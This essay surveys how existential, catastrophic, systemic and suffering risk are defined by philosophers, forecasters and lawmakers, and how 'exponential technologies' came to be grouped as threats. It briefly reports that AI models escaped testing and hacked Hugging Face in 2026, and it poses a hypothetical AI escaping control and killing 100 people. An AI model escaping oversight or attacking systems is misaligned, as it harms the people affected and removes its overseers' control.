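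By 2021 Torres had turned against longtermism. Torres's *Against longtermism* calls it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), in *Current Affairs*, lists what Torres takes longtermists to mean by "our potential": subjugating nature, maximising economic productivity, replacing humanity with a posthuman species, colonising the universe, and filling it with simulated people. Torres's main complaint is that this view leads people to neglect harms such as those of climate change. Tallinn had told CNBC that climate change would not be an existential risk without runaway warming, and Ord wrote that its typical scenarios "would not destroy our potential". Torres replies that even without runaway warming there will be famines, lethal heatwaves and mass migration, and that longtermism gives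 rich people a "moral excuse" to pay little attention to them.

Someone with no posthuman ideal, who cared only about ordinary human lives on Earth, could still leave typical climate change out of the category by distinguishing a terrible disaster from a permanent one, as Greaves does. Leaving climate change out leads to neglecting it only if one also believes that harms outside the category hardly matter. Some longtermists have come close to saying so. Current Affairs quotes Greaves and MacAskill's advice that, when evaluating actions, "we can in the first instance often simply ignore" their effects over the first hundred years. The essay is less fair to Bostrom. It quotes him as making existential risk "priority number one, two, three, and four" but omits the condition he attached. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, he was describing what follows for total utilitarians who are neutral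 about risk.

Belfield, in *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that newer formulations, especially Ord's, avoid them. Cremer and Kemp are less convinced, because the last chapter of Ord's book dwells on transhumanist expansion into space. *Remarks about longtermism*, a forum post, questions why Torres explains "longtermism" through particular interpretations when MacAskill, who proposed the term in 2017, had discussed several definitions.

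### An existentialist reading

In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods complain that nobody in the field discusses what "existential" means. In existentialist philosophy, to exist is to be a particular person who has a body, will die, depends on others, and must find meaning without any guarantee that there is any. Martin Heidegger held that care for oneself and for a world shared with others is built into this kind of existence. Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon wrote about how gender and race shape it.

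These philosophers see mortality as a condition that people have to interpret and live with. Schuster and Woods observe that Bostrom treats it as a problem to solve by becoming posthuman. An existentialist could therefore think that a deathless posthuman future would take away what gives life its meaning, while Bostrom might think that ruling out such a future would be a catastrophe. Schuster and Woods would rather confront present suffering from colonialism, racism and economic oppression, and improve the practices of care that help people survive disasters such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

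A word's history doesn't determine its meaning as a technical term. Greaves has some sympathy with people who find "existential" an odd name for a category that includes outcomes everyone may survive, but she thinks this is a reason to change the name, not the concept. The existentialist reading is a stronger objection to the assumption that everyone would recognise the same future as humanity's potential.

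### Agreement about extinction, and its limits

Extinction is bad on many moral views, including some that give no weight to filling the universe with people. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a vast shared project that deserves our loyalty. Bostrom adds that extinction would frustrate many strong preferences, and that people may have a duty to hand on what their ancestors left them. Cremer and Kemp cite Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future lives. Cremer and Kemp accept that many theories of value give strong reasons for concern about extinction, but deny that these theories also support longtermism. Finneron-Burns's reasons, for instance, would apply almost as strongly to a disaster that killed nearly everyone.

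Some people doubt even that extinction would be very bad. Greaves mentions theories that put much more weight on reducing suffering than on increasing happiness, and the view that humans harm other species so much that their early extinction would be an improvement. She argues that people with these views can still use the wider concept, since they are likely to regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe of the relevant kind. But they would need a different test, because hers measures other losses against extinction. Someone who worries about animals, for example, could measure how much of the value of human lives an event would destroy, leaving aside what humans do to other species.

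A definition also does not have to settle priorities. Bostrom says it is not true by definition that existential catastrophes are bad or that reducing existential risk is right. One existential catastrophe might be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain.

### Maxipok and its critics

Bostrom sets a priority through a separate rule of thumb, maxipok, which is to make existential catastrophe as unlikely as possible. He means it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and accepts that there are other moral ends. Maxipok differs from "maximin", the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is best. Bostrom argues that because no action can remove existential risk entirely, people following maximin should assume that the end is coming and enjoy the time left.

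Maxipok treats all outcomes above the cut-off alike. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, introduced a series of essays called *Better Futures* with the claim that a humanity that survives will probably still get only a small fraction of the value it could have had. *Beyond Existential Risk* followed in January 2026 with a direct attack on the rule. In its main example, terrorists armed with advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its permanent authoritarian controls would make the future 5% less valuable. If the future is otherwise worth 100 units and extinction is worth 0, the choice looks like this:

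| | No world government | World government |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 99% | 100% |
| Value if humanity survives | 100 | 95 |
| Expected value | 99 | 95 |

Under Maxipok, the world government is the better choice because it makes survival more likely. In expectation, the extra safety adds 1 unit of value but the lasting damage removes 5, leaving the world 4 units worse off.

MacAskill and Assadi use the name "Dichotomy" for the rule's assumption that futures are either nearly worthless or nearly ideal, and that no action can lead to anything in between. They quote Bostrom as saying that the concept of existential risk is less useful when likely futures vary continuously in value. They consider three defences of the assumption:

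- Any decent civilisation might eventually find its way to the best kind of society. They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid finding out.
- Value might have a ceiling low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it. They answer that badness seems to have no such limit, so some futures could still be anywhere from slightly bad to appalling.
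- The best use of resources might be so much better than the others that everything else is worth almost nothing by comparison. They are undecided about this, but point out that different groups may control different parts of space. If half of them used their resources in the best way, the future would have about half its possible value.

The forum summary of the paper, *Against Maxipok*, drew several objections. One commenter thought that a large number of independent groups would actually support Dichotomy, because their differences would average out and leave the total hard to influence. Another said that a rule of thumb can't be false and should be judged by whether it gives better advice than other rules people might follow. This commenter also suggested that a weaker assumption might be enough to guide many decisions, namely that most lock-ins that move humanity away from the best futures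 leave less than a tenth of the value and so already count as existential catastrophes.

MacAskill and Assadi would replace the single cut-off with a concern for "grand challenges", which they define as events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This requires much finer judgements about value. In their example, the world government becomes the better choice if its controls reduce the future's value by less than 1% instead of 5%, and people who disagree about the worth of political freedom will disagree about that figure. A third commenter under *Against Maxipok* saw a practical advantage in the older rule, because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

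## How existential risk differs from catastrophic, systemic and suffering risk

"Catastrophic risk" and "systemic risk" sound like synonyms for "x-risk", but they cover different events. Organisers of forecasting tournaments use such terms when they have to decide who was right, and regulators use them when they have to decide whether a company broke the law. Neither group can wait to find out whether harm is permanent, so they tend to replace permanence with something they can count, such as deaths, dollars or computing operations.

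### Global catastrophic risk

In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. They used the term loosely, for any risk that might inflict "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale", and their examples ranged from pandemics to worldwide tyrannies. A disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic losses would qualify, and one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would not. They left the threshold between those figures vague. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 review for the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani call this the most widely used definition, though they find the figures relatively arbitrary.

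Later definitions of catastrophic risk set higher thresholds. In 2016 a report for the Global Challenges Foundation suggested a loss of at least 10% of the world's population. Today that would be about 820 million people, more than eighty times the 2008 figure. In 2022 Cremer's co-author Luke Kemp and other colleagues raised the threshold to 25% and added a second condition, severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply. They wanted a category for disasters without historical precedent, and used the 10% threshold for what they called "global decimation".

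Whether a pandemic counts as catastrophic can depend on the threshold used. Covid-19 killed 7 million people by Sundaram and Mani's lower count, which falls in the vague range of the 2008 definition by deaths alone. Their upper estimate of 20 million is clearly above that range. The influenza of 1918 may have killed as many as 100 million people, ten times the 2008 figure but only about 5.4% of the people then alive. Sundaram and Mani think the Black Death passed the 10% mark, and possibly also a much-disputed fall in population linked to the eruption of Mount Toba in Indonesia.

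Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh define a global catastrophe without numbers, as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. This definition comes closer than a death toll to explaining why such events matter, but it is harder to apply because people would first have to agree on how much the system can withstand.

Writers also disagree about whether global catastrophic risk includes existential risk. In their introduction, Sundaram and Mani treat existential risks as the most extreme global catastrophic risks. But the working definition they adopt later covers only events less severe than existential ones and from which humanity can recover. Human extinction is therefore a global catastrophe only in the first usage. Under that usage, adding an estimate of existential risk to one of global catastrophic risk may count extinction twice.

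### Extinction and collapse

Extinction risk is the part of existential risk in which humanity dies out, and it is easier to turn into a forecasting question than the wider category. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and skilled forecasters how likely catastrophe and extinction were. It defined a catastrophe as an event that killed at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. Neither definition covers a permanent dictatorship that kills no one, though that can also count as an existential catastrophe.

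Societal collapse is the breakdown of the institutions people depend on, such as government, food distribution and health care. It can be confined to one region, as when the western Roman Empire fell, and later generations can rebuild. A high death toll doesn't always cause collapse. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of medieval Europe's population, but nothing resembling a collapse of civilisation followed.

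Collapse is an existential catastrophe only if it is worldwide and humanity never recovers. It can also be a stage on the way to extinction, as in a scenario by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel that Sundaram and Mani describe. The world's oil resources are destroyed, food and health systems fail, and mass starvation and uncontrolled pandemics follow. Civilisation then loses its technology, and the survivors retreat into separate enclaves. The few people left eventually fail to adapt and die in natural disasters. Recovery might still be possible while survivors live in the enclaves, so someone living then could not tell whether the existential catastrophe had already happened.

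Sundaram and Mani define existential risk as the risk of human extinction or "the irreversible collapse of society worldwide". This is narrower than Ord's definition, which also covers a stable world dictatorship, where humanity would survive and institutions would still work.

### Suffering risk

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of far more suffering than all people and animals on Earth have endured so far. For example, a spacefaring civilisation might create and mistreat enormous numbers of conscious machines. Suffering risk concerns the harm that the future would contain, whereas Ord defines existential catastrophe by the loss of future good.

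Existential risk and suffering risk overlap, but neither includes the other. A painless extinction would be an existential catastrophe without any suffering. In Greaves's example, a sadist whose cruelty has no effect after 2200 causes a suffering catastrophe that her definition of existential catastrophe excludes. A world of unending torment would be both. Bostrom's 2013 grid can include this last case because its severity scale continues past "crushing" to "hellish".

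Preventing extinction keeps open every future in which humanity survives, including the terrible ones. People whose main aim is to prevent extreme suffering may therefore care more about improving the long-term future than about preventing extinction.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

In disaster research, a systemic risk arises from the way the parts of a system depend on each other, so that a failure in one place spreads to others. The term describes how harm happens, whatever its size, so a systemic risk may be existential or may cause only financial losses. Mani and colleagues, for example, looked for "pinch points", places where shipping lanes, undersea cables and other critical systems crowd together near volcanoes. They argued that an eruption there could cause worldwide disruption even if it was far smaller than a supervolcano's.

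The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently. Under *Article 3*, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning the capabilities of the most advanced models that can do many kinds of task. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the companies that build products on a model.

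This definition sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to be permanent. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps), so they can classify a model as posing systemic risk before it has harmed anyone. The European Commission can also designate other models that it considers equally capable, and it can change the threshold. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text keeps both the definition of systemic risk and the 10^25 threshold.

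*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the four systemic risks that an EU code of practice singles out: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Several of these also appear in discussions of existential risk, but a company has to manage them long before they could threaten humanity's whole future.

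Chin uses Ord's definition of existential risk and treats it as a subset of "catastrophic risk", which Chin defines as the risk of serious harm on a large scale. Chin's two examples of such harm are "several million fatalities" and severe disruption of politics and society worldwide. The figure is not a strict minimum, and the disruption need not involve any deaths.

### "Catastrophic" in American law

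The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the US government to report on global catastrophic and existential risks every ten years, and defines the two separately in *Title 6* of the U.S. Code. An existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", which excludes permanent collapse and permanent dictatorship. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. Neither definition includes a numerical threshold. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) keep the same distinction in their assessment for RAND, written in response to the act.

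The act's third term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", is broader than its name suggests. It includes any threat that may lead to "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", and this part of the definition doesn't require the damage to be global or lasting. Read literally, it could cover a threat to one country's power grid.

California sets a numerical threshold, and a far lower one than any of the researchers do. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

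- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must be involved in one of three ways. It may give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user. If "several million" means five million, Chin's example of a catastrophe is a hundred thousand times as deadly as California's minimum.

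California legislators lowered the casualty threshold while they worked on the bill. A 2025 State Assembly committee analysis gives it as more than 100 people, and a later one as more than 50. New York's original law of December 2025 used the term "critical harm" and set the minimum at 100 people, but an amended version signed in March 2026 adopted California's term and its figure of more than 50, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois passed its own law in July 2026, with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to those of the other two states.

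SB 53 may still change. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed, after its models escaped from testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027. This review covers how the law defines the models and developers subject to it, but not how it defines catastrophic risk.

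The legislature's findings in SB 53 mention catastrophic risks from hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They don't mention existential risk or explain why the law uses the word "catastrophic".

### Three events compared

Suppose an AI model escapes its developer's control and causes an accident that kills 100 people. In a second case, a terrorist uses a model to design a virus, and the resulting pandemic kills 10% of humanity within two years, after which the survivors recover fully. In a third, a regime uses AI surveillance to take over the world permanently, but nobody dies or is seriously injured and no property is lost. All three cases involve an advanced AI model, so the AI laws could apply.

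| Definition | Accident: 100 dead | Pandemic: 10% dead | Permanent dictatorship: nobody dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe (Ord) | No | No | Yes |
| Human extinction ("existential risk" in the US act of 2022) | No | No | No |
| Worldwide societal collapse | No | Not necessarily | No |
| Suffering catastrophe | No | No | Depends on life under the regime |
| Global catastrophe, 2008 definition | No | Yes | Yes |
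| Global catastrophe, 25% threshold | No | No | No |
| Global catastrophe, US act of 2022 | No | Yes | Probably |
| Catastrophe in the 2022 tournament | No | Yes | No |
| Catastrophe, "several million" deaths or global disorder | No | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophe under SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systemic risk under EU law | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |

The answers for Ord's definition and California's SB 53 are opposite in every column. The pandemic kills over eight million times as many people as the accident, but neither is an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, because humanity recovers from both. The dictatorship kills nobody but is an existential catastrophe because it is permanent. SB 53 counts casualties and property losses, so it covers the pandemic and the accident but not the dictatorship.

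Under EU law, the accident is a borderline case of systemic risk, because a systemic risk must be able to spread at scale and a single accident may not. The accident would still count as a "serious incident", a separate term in the EU AI Act for which one death is enough. The dictatorship fits more easily, because the definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights.

A law can reduce existential risk without using the term. A developer that prevents its models from helping to make biological weapons, to avoid 50 deaths, also makes a pandemic that kills everyone less likely. SB 53 offers less protection against the dictatorship. A gradual takeover might never involve a single incident with enough casualties or damage to meet the threshold, and the law also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government".

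## What makes a technology "exponential", and why AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology are grouped

Bostrom, Ord and Greaves all define existential risk by its outcome, or how much humanity could lose. Many people who warn about AI and biotechnology start instead from how fast these technologies improve, and call them "exponential technologies". The two ideas are distinct, though they often appear together.

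### Growth by a constant percentage

A quantity grows exponentially if it increases by the same percentage in every period. If it starts at V₀ and grows at a rate r per year, its value after t years is

V(t) = V₀ × (1 + r)^t

and it doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + r) years. The standard example is Moore's law, which IEEE's *Exponential Computer-performance Scaling* gives as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or roughly 41% a year. A manufacturer that started with 1 million transistors per chip would reach 2 million after two years, 4 million after four and about 1 billion after twenty. If it added half a million a year instead, it would have only 11 million after twenty years.

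Exponential growth can be slow. CITP Blog's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* gives the example of a bank account that pays 1% a year, where the balance would take about 70 years to double. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar described faster change to DLD News, saying that in computing, biology, energy and manufacturing, the price of a given level of performance falls by at least about 20% a year. At that rate, a price halves in just over three years and drops to about 11% of its starting level in ten.

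Whether a technology counts as exponential also depends on what people measure. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee wrote in *The Second Machine Age* that batteries had not improved exponentially because they are chemical devices, not digital ones. But Mind the Product's *The Exponential Age by Azeem Azhar*, an account of Azhar's ideas, says battery prices are falling exponentially, by 20% a year. Both claims could be right, since the first is about performance and the second is about price.

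None of these figures measures harm. In *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025), Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, argues that potential harms grow as tools become exponentially more powerful and more people get hold of them. That is plausible, but harm doesn't have to grow as fast as performance. For example, a computer that updates a spreadsheet a thousand times faster is not a thousand times more dangerous.

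Harm can also grow when a technology's performance does not improve. Suppose 1,000 people can make a certain weapon, and one person in a million would use it if they could. The chance that any of the 1,000 would use it is about 0.1%. If the weapon stays the same but the number of people who can make it doubles every two years, that number will reach about a million after twenty years, and on average one of them would use it.

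### From Kurzweil to Singularity University

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did much to spread the idea that technologies grow exponentially. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) attributes this growth to feedback, in which engineers use each generation of tools to design the next. Any method eventually reaches its limits, as he expected the shrinking of transistors to do by 2019, but he argued that another then takes over. By his count, the integrated circuits of Moore's law were the fifth method in computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors.

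Kurzweil extended the claim to technical progress as a whole, saying that its rate doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the first brings 20 years of progress at the starting rate, the second 40 and the third 80. On this reckoning, a century's worth of progress takes 25 years, and the 21st century brings about 20,000 years' worth. This broader claim is much harder to check than one about transistor counts, because "a year of progress" has no agreed unit.

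He also applied the idea to nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*, he called nanotechnology an information technology whose capability doubles about every year. He warned readers not to be misled by a slow start. Halfway through the Human Genome Project, researchers had collected only 1% of the genome, but that amount was doubling every year. Seven more doublings would multiply that 1% by 128, more than enough to finish.

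In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which offers professional courses on "exponential technologies". According to Singularity University's *Who founded Singularity?*, Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* inspired Diamandis, who then suggested the university at a dinner. The founders wanted to use these technologies to solve humanity's biggest problems. In a video for the World Economic Forum's *How exponential technologies will disrupt the world* (2015), Diamandis also warned of a commercial threat, a "Kodak moment", named after the film company that failed to adapt to digital photography.

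The list of exponential technologies varies from one author to the next. Singularity University's current course *Understand The Technologies That Will Reshape The World* names AI, biotechnology, robotics and quantum computing. Tech Brew's *Tech is improving at an exponential rate* (2021) gives Azhar's list as computing, biotechnology, renewable energy and 3D printing. These authors chose technologies they expected to transform business and society, and some, such as solar panels, do not threaten human survival.

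Some of the trends have also broken down. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, an older post by Lila Rieber and Luke Muehlhauser, checked the claim that every aspect of information technology grows exponentially. It found that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially, but that processor clock speed had stopped doing so in 2004 and was well short of a projection in Kurzweil's 2005 book. Manufacturers of DRAM, a common type of computer memory, once quadrupled chip capacity every three years, but doubled it only once between 2006 and 2010. Hard drive prices had been falling for about 30 years, but rose after floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in 2011.

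Two of the most important trends here are the falling costs of computing and genome sequencing. Kurzweil reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, which means a doubling roughly every 16 months. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell by about 99.997%, so the price of sequencing one genome in 2005 would now pay for about 33,000.

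### Joy's warning

Kurzweil's forecasts alarmed Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as a new kind of threat. He used "robotics" to mean intelligent machines, so his list is close to today's trio of AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology.

According to Joy, these technologies are alike in that their products can copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but an engineered germ or a robot that builds other robots can multiply. If nothing stopped it from doubling every hour, a single germ or robot would become about 17 million within a day. A small laboratory accident could therefore turn into a worldwide disaster. Joy's most extreme example came from the engineer Eric Drexler, who had imagined artificial "bacteria" that out-compete real ones and reduce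 all life on Earth to dust within days. Nanotechnologists call this scenario "grey goo".

Self-replication is also exponential growth, but in the number of copies over hours or days, whereas Kurzweil's trends describe growth in a technology's performance over years. The two are independent. Smallpox, for example, spread from person to person for centuries without anyone improving it. Faster progress in a technology may let someone build a dangerous replicator sooner, but it doesn't determine how quickly that replicator would spread.

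Joy was just as worried about who could cause such a disaster. Building a nuclear weapon required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information, and governments did most of the work in their own laboratories. The new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and knowledge is easy to copy. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and thought the technologies would give enormous power to small groups and even individuals.

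The problem was harder because companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and nobody could neatly separate the military uses from the civilian ones. Joy rejected technological shields, which he thought would either come too late or be as dangerous as the things they guarded against. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, but he accepted that inspectors would have to monitor private companies on an unprecedented scale. Kurzweil agreed that the technologies were feasible but rejected relinquishment.

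Joy's forecasts have a mixed record after 25 years. He expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, which requires a doubling every 18 months, and by Kurzweil's figures computing per dollar has grown a little faster than that. But Joy also thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years. Kurzweil was only slightly more cautious. When a Nobel laureate said self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil answered that a hundred years of progress would take 25 calendar years. Nobody has built such a machine, though his answer implied that they would arrive in about 2026.

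One weakness of the grouping is that self-replication does not separate the new threats from the old. Joy put the biological weapons of the 20th century in the old category, with nuclear and chemical weapons, because they tended to require large programmes, but a contagious biological weapon also copies itself. Genetic engineering may, however, change how many people could make such a weapon.

"Knowledge alone" is also too strong. A person who knows the genetic sequence of a virus still needs equipment, chemicals and practical skill to make it. AI fits Joy's description only partly. Companies train the most advanced models in enormous data centres full of specialised chips, so building one resembles a nuclear programme more than the work of an individual. But anyone who obtains a trained model's file can copy it.

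### Schmachtenberger's list and Suleyman's pair

Joy's trio reappears in the work of the social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger. According to *Existential Risk and Phase Shifting to a New World System*, on his website Civilization Emerging, he wants to address the risks that arise where globalisation meets exponential technology. An overview on the same site describes AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as "potentially autopoetic". The term, usually spelled "autopoietic", refers to systems that produce and maintain themselves, as a living cell does. According to the overview, failures of such technologies could be "accidentally existential".

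The argument skips some steps, because an accident with a self-producing technology would threaten everyone only if the copies could survive outside the laboratory, did serious harm, and spread faster than people could stop them. Yeast, for example, reproduces without endangering civilisation. The word "potentially" also matters, since biotechnologists already work with things that reproduce, while self-replicating nanomachines remain hypothetical.

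Schmachtenberger's overview doesn't equate exponential technology with existential risk. It has separate categories for violence, which includes war with weapons of mass destruction, and for ecological damage, pandemics and natural disasters, among others. It also treats robotics and quantum computing as exponential, but mentions them as technologies that could bring disaster closer in combination with the first three. The exponential danger that it considers probably closest to a point of no return is disinformation, which spreads without killing anyone directly. (Schmachtenberger also thinks that nearly all catastrophic risks have the same underlying causes.)

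Nanotechnology is no longer central in Suleyman and Bhaskar, in *The Coming Wave*, first published in 2023. They pair AI with synthetic biology, the design of new organisms or the redesign of existing ones, on the grounds that nearly everything in the human world depends on either intelligence or life. Robotics and quantum computing are among the technologies that surround this core. The book lists four features that make the new technologies hard to contain:

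- asymmetry, because a few people can have very large effects
- "hyper-evolution", or extremely rapid improvement
- "omni-use", because the technologies are useful for almost anything
- autonomy, because they can increasingly act without human direction

The list omits self-replication, though that is one way a small group's actions could have large effects. It also omits falling cost, but a review from NDU Press (2025) points out that much of Suleyman and Bhaskar's argument depends on it. They claim that almost every important technology becomes cheaper and easier to use, and then spreads.

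Their most memorable example comes from a seminar on technological risks that Suleyman attended shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic. A professor said that the price of DNA synthesisers, machines that make strands of DNA to order, was falling rapidly. They cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and could fit on a bench in a garage. The professor concluded that a single person probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". Some listeners objected that such diseases must be difficult to create, or that there must be effective controls. Suleyman attributes their reaction to "pessimism aversion", a reluctance to face dark possibilities. That may explain the objections, but it doesn't answer them, because buying a synthesiser is only part of what it would take to design, make and release a deadly virus.

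A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly finds that the book overstates the threat from both technologies. Even in Suleyman's account, the threat is not always existential in Bostrom's sense. In one passage he calls the new technologies an "existential threat to nation-states", meaning they could overturn the present political order. Humanity could survive the end of the nation-state and might even prosper.

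### Five criteria and five technologies

These authors conflate at least five criteria: fast improvement, falling cost, wide access, self-replication and general usefulness. The table applies these criteria to three technologies from their lists, to gene synthesis (the part of biotechnology the professor warned about), and to nuclear weapons, which Joy used as a contrast.

| | Fast improvement | Falling cost | Wide access | Self-replication | General usefulness |
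|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes | For users, yes; training the largest models is very expensive | To use, yes; to build the strongest models, no | Partly: files are easy to copy but need computers to run on | Yes |
| Gene synthesis | Probably | Yes | Growing, but skill still limits it | Not the machine, but a virus made with it could | Within biology |
| Molecular nanotechnology | No: still no working assembler | Unknown | None yet | In theory | In theory |
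| Nuclear weapons | Not any more | No | No: nine states have them | No | No |
| Quantum computing | Yes | Unclear | Limited, mostly through rented machines | No | For certain kinds of problem |

AI comes closest to meeting all five, with gene synthesis next, which gives some support to Suleyman's decision to pair AI with biology. But the evidence for gene synthesis is weaker than it looks, because Kurzweil's dramatic figures are for sequencing, which reads DNA, and a fall in the price of reading DNA doesn't guarantee an equal fall in the price of writing it. Molecular nanotechnology meets the five only in theory, and it is grouped with the other two because of what Drexler and Joy thought it would become.

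Nuclear weapons meet none of the criteria today, yet they are a standard example of an existential risk. Their destructive power grew enormously between 1945 and 1955, by which time the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. No further growth was needed for them to pose an existential risk. Joy thought the danger of extinction depended on the size of the arsenals, and that cutting them to 100 weapons worldwide would remove that danger.

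Other technologies improve quickly without threatening human survival. Azhar estimates, for example, that the price-performance of 3D printing improves by about 29% a year, which means it doubles in under three years. Better batteries and solar panels might even reduce a global danger by slowing climate change. Quantum computers are a less clear case because they could help people break some of the encryption that protects communications. That could do great damage, but there is no obvious way for it to end humanity by itself.

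"Exponential" and "existential" are therefore different categories that overlap. A technology can double in performance every year without becoming dangerous, or be dangerous enough to end humanity even if it never improves. Some existential risks, such as an asteroid impact, involve no technology.

The five criteria are still useful because they affect different parts of a danger. Self-replication affects how far a single accident could spread, and wide access affects how many people could start one. Falling cost tends to widen access. General usefulness makes a technology harder to restrict, because people lose more by giving it up. Fast improvement mainly affects how much time there is to prepare and how soon existing safeguards go out of date. For example, if computing per dollar keeps doubling every 16 months, the computing for an AI training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations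 will cost less than 1% as much in ten years, and many more organisations will be able to afford it.

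## The technologies beyond AI that are called existential risks

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed eleven ways intelligent life on Earth could end fairly suddenly. He ranked them roughly by probability, though he meant the ranking as a basis for discussion. Misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second and badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

The table compares Bostrom's ranking with the estimates in Ord's 2020 book for the following hundred years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post, discusses Ord's estimates in detail. The comparison is rough because Bostrom ranked causes of extinction, while Ord's figures also cover unrecoverable collapse and dystopia.

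| Bostrom's rank, 2002 | Danger | Ord's estimate, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Part of "other" risks: 1 in 50 |
| 2 | Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Shutdown of a simulation we live in | None |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | 1 in 10 (unaligned AI) |
| 5 | Genetically engineered pathogen | 1 in 30 |
| 6 | Accident with nanotechnology | Part of "other" risks |
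| 7 | Something unforeseen | 1 in 30 |
| 8 | Physics disaster | Part of "other" risks |
| 9 | Natural disease | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | 1 in 1,000 (all climate change) |

Ord's "other" risks also include dystopian regimes, aliens, and microbes that spacecraft bring back from other planets.

### What it takes to get on the list

Bostrom applied the label broadly, to any danger that people couldn't rule out at the time, such as the first atomic test. He doubted that even an all-out nuclear war would kill everyone, but he included it because nobody could be sure it wouldn't.

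Almost anything could qualify under this rule. The third entry is the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and that whoever runs it will switch it off. Bostrom thought it would be "intellectually dishonest" to leave this out while the argument for it remained unrefuted.

He didn't apply the rule consistently. He left out supervolcanoes, solar flares and gamma-ray bursts because they seemed too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster, although nobody could rule them out either. Yet he kept particle-physics experiments that, according to the best theories, cannot cause a disaster. He was also judging whether each danger was likely enough to mention, and most of the disagreement since then has been about likelihood. Someone can agree that a danger belongs on the list and still think it hardly worth any effort.

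### Engineered pathogens and mirror life

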